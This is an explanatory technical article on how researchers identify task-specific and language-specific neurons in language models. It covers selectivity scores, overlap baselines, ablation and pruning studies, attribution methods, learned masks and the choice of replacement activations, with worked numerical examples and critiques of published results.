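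Addition problems of the same length can differ in difficulty. For example, 18 + 25 requires carrying a digit, while 14 + 23 does not. The researcher should check that the model makes more errors, or assigns a lower probability to the correct answer, when it has to carry. Replacing "pens" with an invented word in half of the prompts would make them less familiar without changing the arithmetic. If sparsity changes more with the invented words than with carrying, it measures unfamiliarity. A study without matched pairs needs about 460 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B.

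Some tasks, such as writing code and writing poetry, cannot share a text. The researcher can then fit a statistical model to individual tokens:

log(active neurons) = task effect + a × log(position) + b × log(word frequency) + c × log(prompt length) + error

This adjustment is reliable only where the tasks overlap. If every poem is shorter than every program, no formula can separate the effect of poetry from that of length. The predictability of the next token probably explains much of the difference that Song and colleagues found. But a task may be hard because its tokens are difficult to predict, so adjusting for predictability as well could remove part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

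## Whether different tasks activate different neurons

A matched comparison can show that addition activates more neurons than finding a number, but not whether addition uses the same neurons plus a few more or a largely different set. To find out, researchers record how often each neuron is active on each task and pick out the neurons that are active more often on one task than the other.

### Naming a task's neurons

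The usual procedure has three steps:

1. For each neuron i and task t, compute p_i(t), the share of the task's tokens on which the neuron is active.
2. Score how unevenly the neuron's shares are spread over the tasks.
3. Choose a cut-off for the score. The neurons that pass it are the task's neurons.

A common selectivity score is the entropy of the shares. Dividing each share by the neuron's total over all tasks gives q_i(t), and

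entropy = −Σ_t q_i(t) ln q_i(t)

The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active on only one task. With three tasks it reaches its maximum, ln 3 or 1.10, when the neuron is equally active on all of them. A low score therefore means a selective neuron:

| | Arithmetic | Translation | Code | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 |
| Neuron B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.10 |
| Neuron C | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

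A cut-off of 0.5 selects A and C. But C is active on only two of every 1,000 arithmetic tokens, and its perfect score may come from one rare word. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a minimum activation rate, because neurons that are hardly ever active trivially get a low entropy. If a neuron must also be active on at least 50% of some task's tokens, only A remains, and it is assigned to arithmetic.

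One neuron can count as specific to several tasks. A neuron that is active on 55% of tokens in arithmetic and code but never in translation has an entropy of 0.69, so a looser cut-off of 0.7 assigns it to both arithmetic and code. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that researchers may call a neuron language-specific even when several languages share it. A neuron that is active on 90% of tokens in translation and code but never in arithmetic is also listed under translation and code, although its distinguishing feature is that it is inactive on arithmetic.

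The score also depends on which tasks are compared. If we add physics problems and neuron A is active on 60% of their tokens, its entropy rises to 0.88, above the cut-off of 0.5, so it no longer qualifies. The neuron may respond to any text with numbers in it, not just arithmetic.

### Overlap and its baselines

The standard way to compare two active sets is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

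J = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

It runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. But unrelated sets also overlap by chance. If each set holds a fraction a of n neurons, chosen at random, they share about a²n neurons and their union holds about 2an − a²n, so

chance overlap ≈ a / (2 − a)

| Share of neurons in each set | Chance overlap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
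| 80% | 0.67 |

An overlap of 0.3 is therefore high if each set contains 1% of the neurons, but slightly below chance if each contains half. Some researchers divide the number of shared neurons by the size of one set instead of the union. The overlap expected by chance is then a, the fraction of neurons in each set, so the two scores are not comparable.

The other baseline is the overlap between two samples of the same task. It is rarely 1, because different arithmetic problems activate somewhat different neurons. In the digit classifier that Pei and colleagues tested, the Jaccard overlap was 0.79 for two images of the same digit and 0.38 for images of two different digits, against a chance level of 0.18. We need the same-digit figure to tell how much of the gap between 0.38 and 1 comes from ordinary variation between images.

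### Emergent modularity

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for specialised neurons in T5 and in Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. They defined 576 narrow functions, each a yes-or-no question about a text: 529 were about which of two meanings a word had, 39 were about whether a factual statement was correct, and 8 came from standard language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

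They scored each neuron by average precision. They ranked the texts from highest to lowest by the neuron's highest activation on any token. At each "yes" text, they calculated the share of texts so far that were "yes", then averaged those shares. If a neuron ranks four texts as yes, no, yes, no, its score is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Unlike entropy, this score uses the strength of the activation.

For each function, the researchers took the top 1% of neurons in a layer. In untrained models, the sets for different functions shared about 1% of their neurons, as expected by chance. In trained models, functions of the same type shared far more neurons than functions of different types. The sets for factual and language tasks also overlapped more than expected by chance, so some neurons ranked in the top 1% for both.

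Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these neurons cluster together. T5 has no experts, so they divided its neurons into groups after training without changing the model. For the language tasks, 12% of the groups held significantly more top neurons than chance would predict, compared with 0.7% when they grouped the same neurons at random. For word meanings, the figures were 34% and 25%. Most of the apparent clustering for word meanings therefore also appears in random groups, because the same neurons score well on many pairs of meanings.

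So far this is only a difference in activity. To test what the groups do, the researchers ranked them by their scores on four datasets and added noise to the top 10% in T5's last four layers, about 3% of all its groups. Accuracy on those datasets fell by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing, but it also fell on five other datasets that were not used to choose the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the groups' role generalises, but it also means that the damage was not selective, at least among these nine datasets. All nine involve classifying sentences or passages, so the groups may serve something these tasks share.

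A test on Switch Transformer comes closer to showing a match between experts and tasks. The model averaged 74.5% on seven tasks when fine-tuned with only the experts that specialised in each task, and 72.8% with the same number of other experts. The unrestricted model averaged 73.2%. The 1.7-point gap between specialised and other experts is small, but fine-tuning may have let the other experts partly compensate.

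### Language-specific neurons

The best-known evidence of selective damage concerns natural languages. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages through LLaMA-2 and applied the entropy score above, which they call LAPE. They counted a neuron as active when its gate value was above zero. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and set the activity floor at the 95th percentile of all the shares, so a neuron in the 70-billion-parameter model had to be active on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language.

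This left about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons. English had only 836, and each of the other languages had between about 5,000 and 6,200. Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero at a time and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. The last column below averages the results of zeroing each of the other five languages' neurons:

| Language of the question | Unmodified | Random neurons zeroed | Own neurons zeroed | Another language's neurons zeroed |
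|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Zeroing a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.4 points on average, while zeroing random neurons did not lower it. Zeroing another language's neurons lowered it by 0.6 points, so the effect was only partly selective. This drop was largest between related languages. For example, zeroing the French neurons reduced the Spanish score to 2.29, nearly as low as zeroing the Spanish neurons did. Chinese and Japanese shared about 25% of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages share.

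Random neurons are a lenient control, since most of them are active less often than the ones that meet the floor. Tang and colleagues also tried zeroing neurons that were active on more than 95% of a language's tokens, regardless of their activity in other languages. This produced no clear pattern by language, so high activity alone does not identify language neurons. When the researchers instead set the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%.

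Other researchers have since used the same score with different settings. For example, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) keeps 1% to 5% of neurons, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the score to programming languages.

### Language or script

Tang and colleagues found these neurons concentrated near the input and output. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and each of the last four had more than 1,000. This suggests that the neurons may handle the written form of a language such as French rather than its meaning or grammar, since neurons for those would not need to be near the input and output.

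In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and identified each version's neurons separately. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Jaccard overlap between a language's original and romanised versions was typically below 0.3, and the romanised versions had almost no overlap with English. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect on which neurons were identified. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7.

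Verma and colleagues' description of the sets for the two scripts as nearly disjoint is too strong for the languages near the top of the range. If each set holds about 1% of the neurons, the overlap expected by chance is 0.005, so an overlap of 0.3 is some 60 times chance. Compared with the shuffled text, a rough baseline that keeps the same language and script, changing the script removes more than half of the overlap. Most neurons named for Hindi thus seem to respond to Hindi in its usual script. The same could happen with tasks. For example, a set of "code neurons" may respond to brackets and indentation and have little to do with programming.

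### Interventions that failed

If these neurons held a model's ability in a language, strengthening them should improve its performance in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English, then tested them in other languages while replacing the activations of the target language's neurons with fixed values, such as each neuron's average or 90th percentile on that language's Wikipedia. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, no score rose by a full point, and many fell. Fine-tuning only the language's neurons did not help either, and gave results similar to fine-tuning randomly chosen ones.

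Mondal and colleagues also conclude that setting the neurons to zero does little harm. Their figures support this for XNLI, where zeroing the LAPE neurons cost at most 1.5 points. They don't support it for XQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

| | Unmodified | LAPE neurons zeroed | Neurons from the other method zeroed |
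|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 42 |
| Llama, Hindi | 38 | 23 | 38 |
| Llama, Chinese | 56 | 33 | 55 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 39 | 13 | 39 |
| Mistral, Hindi | 38 | 22 | 33 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 47 | 14 | 48 |

The LAPE neurons may matter more for producing text in a language than for understanding it. This would be consistent with both results, since XNLI only requires choosing a label, while XQuAD requires an answer in the target language.

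The last column comes from a selection method that Mondal and colleagues designed to avoid LAPE's dependence on the set of languages. It ranks neurons by how often they exceed a high percentile of the activations. The paper's text describes a percentile of the overall distribution, but the printed formula uses the neuron's own activations in the same language, which would make every neuron exceed the threshold 10% of the time. The two methods select largely different neurons. Setting the second group to zero had almost no effect, but setting it to its 10th percentile reduced Mistral's exact-match score to 0 in all three languages. Two methods can therefore produce lists of "Chinese neurons" that barely overlap, and whether removing a list's neurons does damage depends on what replaces their activations.

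### Seven functions in chat models

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Configurable Foundation Models*, extended the search from languages to broader abilities. They collected 1,000 conversations for each of seven functions: coding, mathematics, linguistic analysis, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. Each conversation required only one function. They averaged every neuron's absolute activation over each conversation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, then scored the neuron on each function by average precision. Because the seven functions were equally common, a neuron that responded at random would score about 0.14.

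In most layers, the best neurons for coding, mathematics and translation scored above 0.8. The researchers suggest that these functions stand out because their text looks different from ordinary English. This calls for caution, because a neuron could score well just by detecting symbols or foreign words.

For most pairs of functions, the top 5% of neurons overlapped at close to the chance level of 0.05, although translation and linguistic analysis shared more. To test for selective damage, Xiao and colleagues set each function's top 5% to zero and measured the percentage rise in perplexity on all seven functions.

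The rise was generally largest on the function whose neurons they had pruned. This is better evidence than a difference in activity, and the tasks are closer to those people usually have in mind when they ask what a model engages. But the researchers measured how predictable the text was, not whether the model could still solve the problems. They also appear to have measured the damage on the same conversations they used to find the neurons, which would bias the result towards the pruned function.

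Performance on some tasks may drop whichever neurons are pruned. If perplexity on code rises by 30% no matter which neurons are removed, a 30% rise after pruning the coding neurons is not evidence that those neurons are specific to coding. A fair test compares that rise with the rise on code after pruning the same number of neurons selected for another task.

The pattern had two exceptions. Pruning the knowledge neurons in Llama, or the translation neurons in Mistral, substantially damaged all the other functions. Xiao and colleagues suspect that these sets included resident neurons, which are active on most inputs.

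### Neurons active on every task

Average precision can pick out neurons that are active on every task, because it depends only on how a neuron's activations rank the texts. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5.2 on every knowledge question and 5.0 on every other text would score 1, since all the knowledge questions rank above the other texts. Zeroing that neuron would still remove an activation of at least 5 from every task. The entropy score would reject it because it is active equally often on all of them.

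Resident neurons, which are active on every task, also distort counts and overlaps. If a layer of 1,000 neurons has 60 residents and each task activates 40 of the others at random, every task has 100 active neurons. Two tasks share the 60 residents and about 2 others, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.45, more than eight times the chance level for sets of that size. A researcher might conclude that the tasks rely on related mechanisms, but without the residents the overlap is 0.02, which is what chance predicts.

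The count has the same problem. If a new task activates 80 of the other neurons instead of 40, the total rises only from 100 to 140. The doubling is hard to see because 60 of the neurons in each total provide no information about the task.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses a baseline with no selectivity step, consisting of all the neurons whose activation stays above zero throughout a language's sentences. These sets are relatively large and overlap across languages, so the study also applies LAPE.

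It is sensible to leave residents, the neurons that are active on every token, out of an overlap score, but they may still respond to the task. A resident could activate twice as strongly on arithmetic as on translation. An active set lists only which neurons were active, so activation strength needs a separate comparison.

### Pruning by task

A different way to test whether tasks need different neurons is to keep each task's neurons and remove the rest. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SEAP*, did this with LLaMA-2. They sorted benchmarks into five categories, such as mathematics, code and common sense, and ran examples from each category through the model. They then scored each neuron by how much its activation varied:

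importance = (variance of activation) × (squared length of its weight vector)

Each category has a mask that lists the neurons and attention heads least important to it. When a new question arrives, a small classifier predicts its category and switches off the parts in the matching mask.

After SEAP pruned half of the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 59.4% to 47.0%. With FLAP, an earlier method that prunes the same parts for every task, it fell to 35.3%. Guessing would give about 33%, so SEAP kept about half of the model's advantage over guessing and FLAP kept almost none.

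Part of the gap came from how SEAP divides the pruning between layers. When Liang and colleagues gave FLAP the same division, it reached 38.9%. The remaining 8 points probably come from the choice of examples, because both methods used the same importance formula. But SEAP chose its masks using benchmark questions similar to the test questions, so the masks may suit question-and-answer text in general, and the result doesn't establish that mathematics and code need different neurons.

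Swapping masks between tasks would settle whether different tasks use different neurons, and Liang and colleagues ran a version of this test. They pruned the model using one dataset at a time and measured its accuracy on the others. Accuracy usually fell less when the two datasets came from the same category, and pruning with a related dataset sometimes worked better than pruning with the target dataset itself. They give no figures, so it is hard to judge how selective the masks are. Two masks that each keep 80% of the neurons would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.67 even if the neurons were chosen at random.

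SEAP also tests something different from the language studies. It shows that keeping a task's chosen neurons is enough to preserve some of the performance, but not that removing only those neurons would harm the task more than it would harm other tasks. Liang and colleagues present heatmaps as evidence of task-specific patterns, but these show the inputs to the feed-forward layers, and the coordinates of those inputs are not neurons.

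### Neurons shared within one text

Even two texts from the same task can have quite different active sets. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, found that the tokens of one text tend to share their most strongly active neurons, a pattern they call flocking. They divided each token's activation vector by its length, so that no token could dominate, and combined the results over the text:

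s_i = √(Σ over tokens of (h_i / ‖h‖)²)

They then took the set of neurons with the largest s_i in each text and computed the Jaccard overlap between the sets. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the overlap between samples of Wikipedia articles was low in most layers unless the sets were large.

Flocking is the basis of Griffin, the method that Ma and colleagues compared with their own. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, Llama 2 7B scored 77.4 with all of its neurons and 77.2 with only the half that Griffin selected based on the prompt. It scored 56.6 with a fixed half, chosen by the size of the neurons' weights. So the neurons that are active on a prompt are good enough for continuing it, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether removing them would harm that continuation more than other text.

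It is unclear what the tokens of a text share that causes flocking. The task alone can't explain it, because the model was predicting the next token in all the Wikipedia samples, and they still differed. The samples were also similar in style, so the most likely causes of the differences between articles are the topic and its vocabulary. But Dong and colleagues also saw flocking on randomised inputs, which have no topic. Some flocking may arise because attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that all the tokens in a text share some information about their context.

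To separate the explanations, a researcher could change one thing at a time:

- Task: ask for a summary and then a translation of the same encyclopaedia article on volcanoes.
- Topic: ask for summaries of encyclopaedia articles on volcanoes and on taxation.
- Style: ask for summaries of an encyclopaedia article and a children's story, both on volcanoes.

The instruction has to come before the article, or the model will process the article identically in both versions of the first pair. If the overlap is lowest when the topic changes, a comparison between arithmetic and history questions may mostly measure the difference in subject matter.

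The shared neurons can also change during a long answer. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) plots activations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as it works through mathematics and science problems. Important neurons become active again at intervals, so the method updates its selection periodically instead of fixing it after the prompt. An active set taken from the first 50 tokens of an answer may therefore miss neurons that the model uses later.

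Flocking particularly affects the same-task baseline. If a researcher collects ten arithmetic texts and splits each text's tokens in half between two samples, the samples will overlap heavily because they come from the same texts. Translation will then look very different from arithmetic, but so would ten new arithmetic texts. Researchers can avoid this by assigning each whole text to one sample, or by using enough texts that no single topic dominates.

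## Whether active neurons are the ones that matter causally

A neuron that is active on only one task may still have no effect on the model's answers, and a barely active neuron may determine them.

### An active neuron with no effect

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The parents". Its answer score is its score for "are" minus its score for "is", so it chooses "are" when the result is positive. One layer's output has two coordinates, and later layers use only the second to choose the verb:

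answer score = 2 × (second coordinate) − 0.6

| | Activation | Vector it adds to the output | Answer score if zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 8 | (8, 0) | 0.4 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | −0.6 |

With both neurons active, the answer score is 0.4. Neuron 1 has 16 times the activation of neuron 2 and writes a vector 16 times as long, so a threshold on either quantity would drop neuron 2 first. But zeroing neuron 1 changes nothing, while zeroing neuron 2 makes the model choose "is".

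If we add neuron 3, which writes (0, 5), and neuron 4, which writes (0, −5), their outputs cancel and the answer score is still 0.4. Zeroing neuron 3 alone lowers the score to −9.6, and zeroing neuron 4 alone raises it to 10.4. Zeroing both leaves it at 0.4. So whether the score moves away from 0.4 when neuron 3 is zeroed depends on whether neuron 4 is zeroed too.

### Attribution

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate each neuron's effect with an attribution score:

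attribution of neuron i = (h_i − h_i′) × (gradient of the answer score with respect to h_i)

Here h_i′ is the neuron's activation on a comparison input, or zero if there isn't one. With h_i′ = 0, neuron 1 has an attribution of 8 × 0 = 0 and neuron 2 has an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Zeroing neuron 2 also lowers the score by exactly 1.

The match is exact only because the example is linear. Suppose the answer score rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, although zeroing the neuron would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients reduces this error by raising the activation from h_i′ to h_i in steps and averaging the gradients at those steps. With ten steps from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and zero afterwards. The average gradient is 0.3, and multiplying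 it by the change in activation gives an estimate of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

Engineers have tested using attribution to decide which neurons to skip. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, found that switching off neurons with small outputs greatly reduced accuracy in models with GELU or SiLU. When they ranked neurons by output times gradient, they could switch off 60% in Llama-3-8B while losing less than 5% of its score for matching reference texts. They report a 30–40% accuracy advantage over the methods they compared. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WINA*, also say that ranking by magnitude alone caused significant errors in earlier methods.

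Attribution scores have a weakness that magnitudes don't share to the same degree. Switching off one neuron changes the gradients of others, so scores computed on the intact model may be wrong once pruning starts. Song and colleagues found that this error was worse in feed-forward layers than elsewhere. Recomputing every score after each removal would be too slow, so they add a correction:

corrected score = h_i × gradient_i + ½ × h_i × (L2 of all the gradients in the layer)

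The L2 term is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction depends only on the neuron's own output and pulls the ranking back towards magnitude. In the two-neuron example, the L2 of the gradients is 2 and the corrected scores are 8 for neuron 1 and 1.5 for neuron 2, so the correction would keep the wrong neuron. The correction evidently helps on average in real models, but the final ranking is a compromise between attribution and magnitude.

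### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used attribution to find how few neurons a model needs to match a verb to its subject. They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence. The simplest is "The parents", which needs "are". A harder one is "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The answer score is the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the other form.

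For each kind of sentence, the procedure was:

1. Compute the attribution of every neuron at every token, using the partner sentence as the comparison input, and average it over 300 training pairs.
2. Take the k neurons with the highest attribution as the circuit.
3. On 40 new pairs, set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and record the answer score.
4. Set the neurons in the circuit to their averages instead, leave the rest alone, and record the answer score again.

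The third step gives the circuit's faithfulness, and the fourth gives its completeness:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing)

completeness = (score without the circuit − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing)

"Nothing" means every neuron is set to its average value. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name. Suppose the full model scores 5 and the model with nothing scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 1.4, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

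Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the layers' outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with neurons. Earlier comparisons of "neurons" with sparse autoencoder features had often used the output coordinates, which made neurons look like a worse unit than they are.

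With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. The researchers closed the gap with RelP, an attribution method that treats parts of the model as constants so that one gradient calculation is enough. For example, RelP fixes the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input. It also halves the gradients wherever the layer multiplies two quantities. If a gate value of 2 and an up-projection of 3 give an activation of 6, ordinary gradients would credit each with the whole 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients credits each with 3.

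With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits built from neuron activations were also much smaller than those built from layer outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the researchers computed attributions without partner sentences.

### What the figure of 200 leaves out

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, so 200 neurons are about 0.04% of them. The table compares this with the number of neurons that would be active in a model of this size at three activation ratios from other studies:

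| | Share of neurons | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement circuit, all tokens together | 0.04% | 200 |
| ReLU model trained with an activity penalty | 0.5% per token | 2,300 |
| T5 with ReLU | 2.7% per token | 12,400 |
| Llama-3-8B after switching off 60% by attribution | 40% per token | 183,500 |

(The last row assumes that the 60% applies equally to feed-forward neurons.)

The gap is wider than the table shows, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two members of the circuit. "The secretaries near the cars" has six token positions, including a marker at the start, so there are about 2.75 million candidates. In a larger circuit of 500 for sentences of this kind, neuron 12,056 of layer 19 appears at least three times: at the subject, "near" and the last noun. The circuit of about 200 therefore probably contains fewer than 200 different neurons.

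But the circuit covers only the choice between two forms of a verb. Suppose a neuron detects that a verb should come next, and has an activation of 6 on both "The parents" and "The parent". Its attribution is (6 − 6) × gradient = 0, whatever the gradient. Without this neuron the model might continue with an adjective, but the answer score would not reflect that, because it compares only "are" with "is". Any other neuron with the same activation on both sentences also gets zero attribution. An activation ratio counts the verb-detecting neuron, along with all the others that help the model process English.

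The circuit also leaves out attention, which ran normally throughout, and does not show how its neurons are connected. When the researchers kept the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and pruned the connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

A neuron can have a high attribution without being specific to the task. In further studies with the chat version of the model, Arora and colleagues computed attributions without a comparison input. They found 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many tokens, and removed them by hand because they seemed to carry no information about the task. These resident neurons are active on everything, and comparison inputs would probably have cancelled much of their effect.

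In one of these studies, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold, and the researchers selected 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". Across the 50 questions in the dataset, changing the activation of just one neuron, a tiny part of any count of active neurons, could change the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

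These results show that a small set of neurons can control a narrow choice. The researchers selected all their circuits by attribution, so they didn't test how well a ranking by activation would have done.

### Learned masks

Attribution scores neurons separately, but a task needs a set of neurons that work together. Testing every possible set is hopeless: 1,300 neurons form more than 100 billion groups of four. Researchers can instead give each neuron a gate z_i, which is 1 to keep the neuron and 0 to remove it, and train the gates to minimise

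task error + λ × (number of gates that are open)

The second term is an L0 penalty that counts the components needed for the task, unlike the L0 of an activation vector, which counts all the non-zero components.

Training requires gradients, and a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has none. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this by making the gates random. They were pruning whole networks during training, but the method also works for finding circuits. Each gate draws a number s between 0 and 1, stretches it, and clips the result:

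z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

An s of 0.05 gives −0.04, which becomes 0. An s of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and 0.97 gives 1.064, which becomes 1. The gate can therefore be exactly 0 (closed) or exactly 1 (open). The probability that a gate isn't closed changes smoothly as training adjusts the distribution of s, so the penalty sums these probabilities over the gates instead of counting the gates that aren't closed. Unlike an L1 penalty, this penalty doesn't shrink the values that remain.

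De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, applied such gates to subject-verb agreement in a recurrent language model with 1,300 hidden units. When a gate selected a unit, they replaced its activation with a learned value. They trained the gates and values to make the model prefer the wrong verb form. Changing five units at the subject flipped the verb in 88.8% of sentences, and changing about three units at every word flipped it in 99.3%.

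They also penalised changes to the model's other predictions, because a unit that disrupts every prediction would also flip the verb. When they changed units at every word, this penalty reduced the average disturbance from 0.208 to 0.075 and lowered the success rate by only half a point. This directly tests selectivity, which Arora and colleagues did not report for their agreement circuits.

Although the five units can change the answer, they may not be all the units that normally produce it. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the model stores the subject's number in other units and uses the five to start that memory. Over 25 runs of the version that changed every word, three units were selected every time and three others in 32% to 56% of runs, so a list from a single run would have been partly arbitrary.

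### Models with very few weights

The size of a circuit also depends on how the model was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had very few input and output connections.

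They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that kept the task's prediction error at or below a target when activations outside the circuit were replaced with their averages over the training text. At any given target, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

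Two models with similar abilities can need very different numbers of components for the same task. Similarly, an activity penalty can change L0 by a factor of 30 with little effect on accuracy.

An ordinary activity count would have missed these circuits, because Gao and colleagues kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each place in the model, which gave every task the same limit on L0. Even knowing which neurons are active can be uninformative. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one, so it is active in both cases and only its sign determines the answer.

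The researchers also checked one circuit by using it to predict a mistake. The model decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This test is stronger evidence than ablation alone because it involves no artificial activations. The drawback is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

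Learned masks found much smaller circuits than attribution did at every target. This suggests the task may need fewer than the 200 neurons in Llama, though the comparison comes from much smaller models. The choice of mask matters too. Pruning with gates like those of Louizos and colleagues did not beat the researchers' own method.

### Sparsity as the number of neurons that suffice

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) measured sparsity directly by how few neurons could reproduce a network's output. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to handle new ones. Their network had one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. Its input was 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and it had to learn which three to multiply to get the correct answer.

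One study measured sparsity by ranking the neurons by the size of their incoming weights, removing the smallest, and finding the fewest that could be kept without changing any prediction. This number fell by orders of magnitude just as the network began to get new examples right. In five runs, the final networks needed 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

Those numbers match two ways of computing the answer. With eight neurons, each can detect one of the eight possible combinations of the three relevant numbers. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six, and they speculate that the networks use something similar. Four neurons are enough to compute the answer, but training never found that solution, so even in this tiny task a trained network needs more neurons than the minimum possible.

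Because L0 counts active neurons per input, it can understate as well as overstate how many suffice for a whole task. In the eight-neuron version, only one combination can be present at a time, so a layer with just these eight neurons has an L0 of 1 on every input. If the layer kept only the neuron active on one example, it would get most other examples wrong.

### What to put in place of an activation

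All of these counts depend on what replaces the activations of the removed neurons. Suppose that neuron P has an activation of 2.5 on plural subjects and 1.5 on singular ones, and that neuron Q has an activation of 6 on both. Their averages over general text are 0.2 and 0.5, and each unit of activation adds one to the answer score. On a plural sentence, ablating each neuron lowers the score by:

| Replacement | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
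|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5 | 6 |
| Average over general text | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Average over the task's sentences | 0.5 | 0 |
| Activation on the partner sentence | 1 | 0 |

Q matters more than P with either of the top two replacements, and only P matters with the bottom two. Gao and colleagues use the average over general training text, so their circuits have to include neurons like Q. Arora and colleagues appear to use the average over the task's own sentences, which keeps Q's contribution in place even if the circuit leaves Q out. The sizes of their circuits are therefore not comparable.

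Zero is a natural replacement for a neuron's activation only if zero means the neuron is off. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) points out that masking by zero assumes the zero vector carries no information. One of the units that De Cao and colleagues found had to be set to −1.00 to make the verb singular and to 0.52 to make it plural, so zero lies between its singular and plural values.

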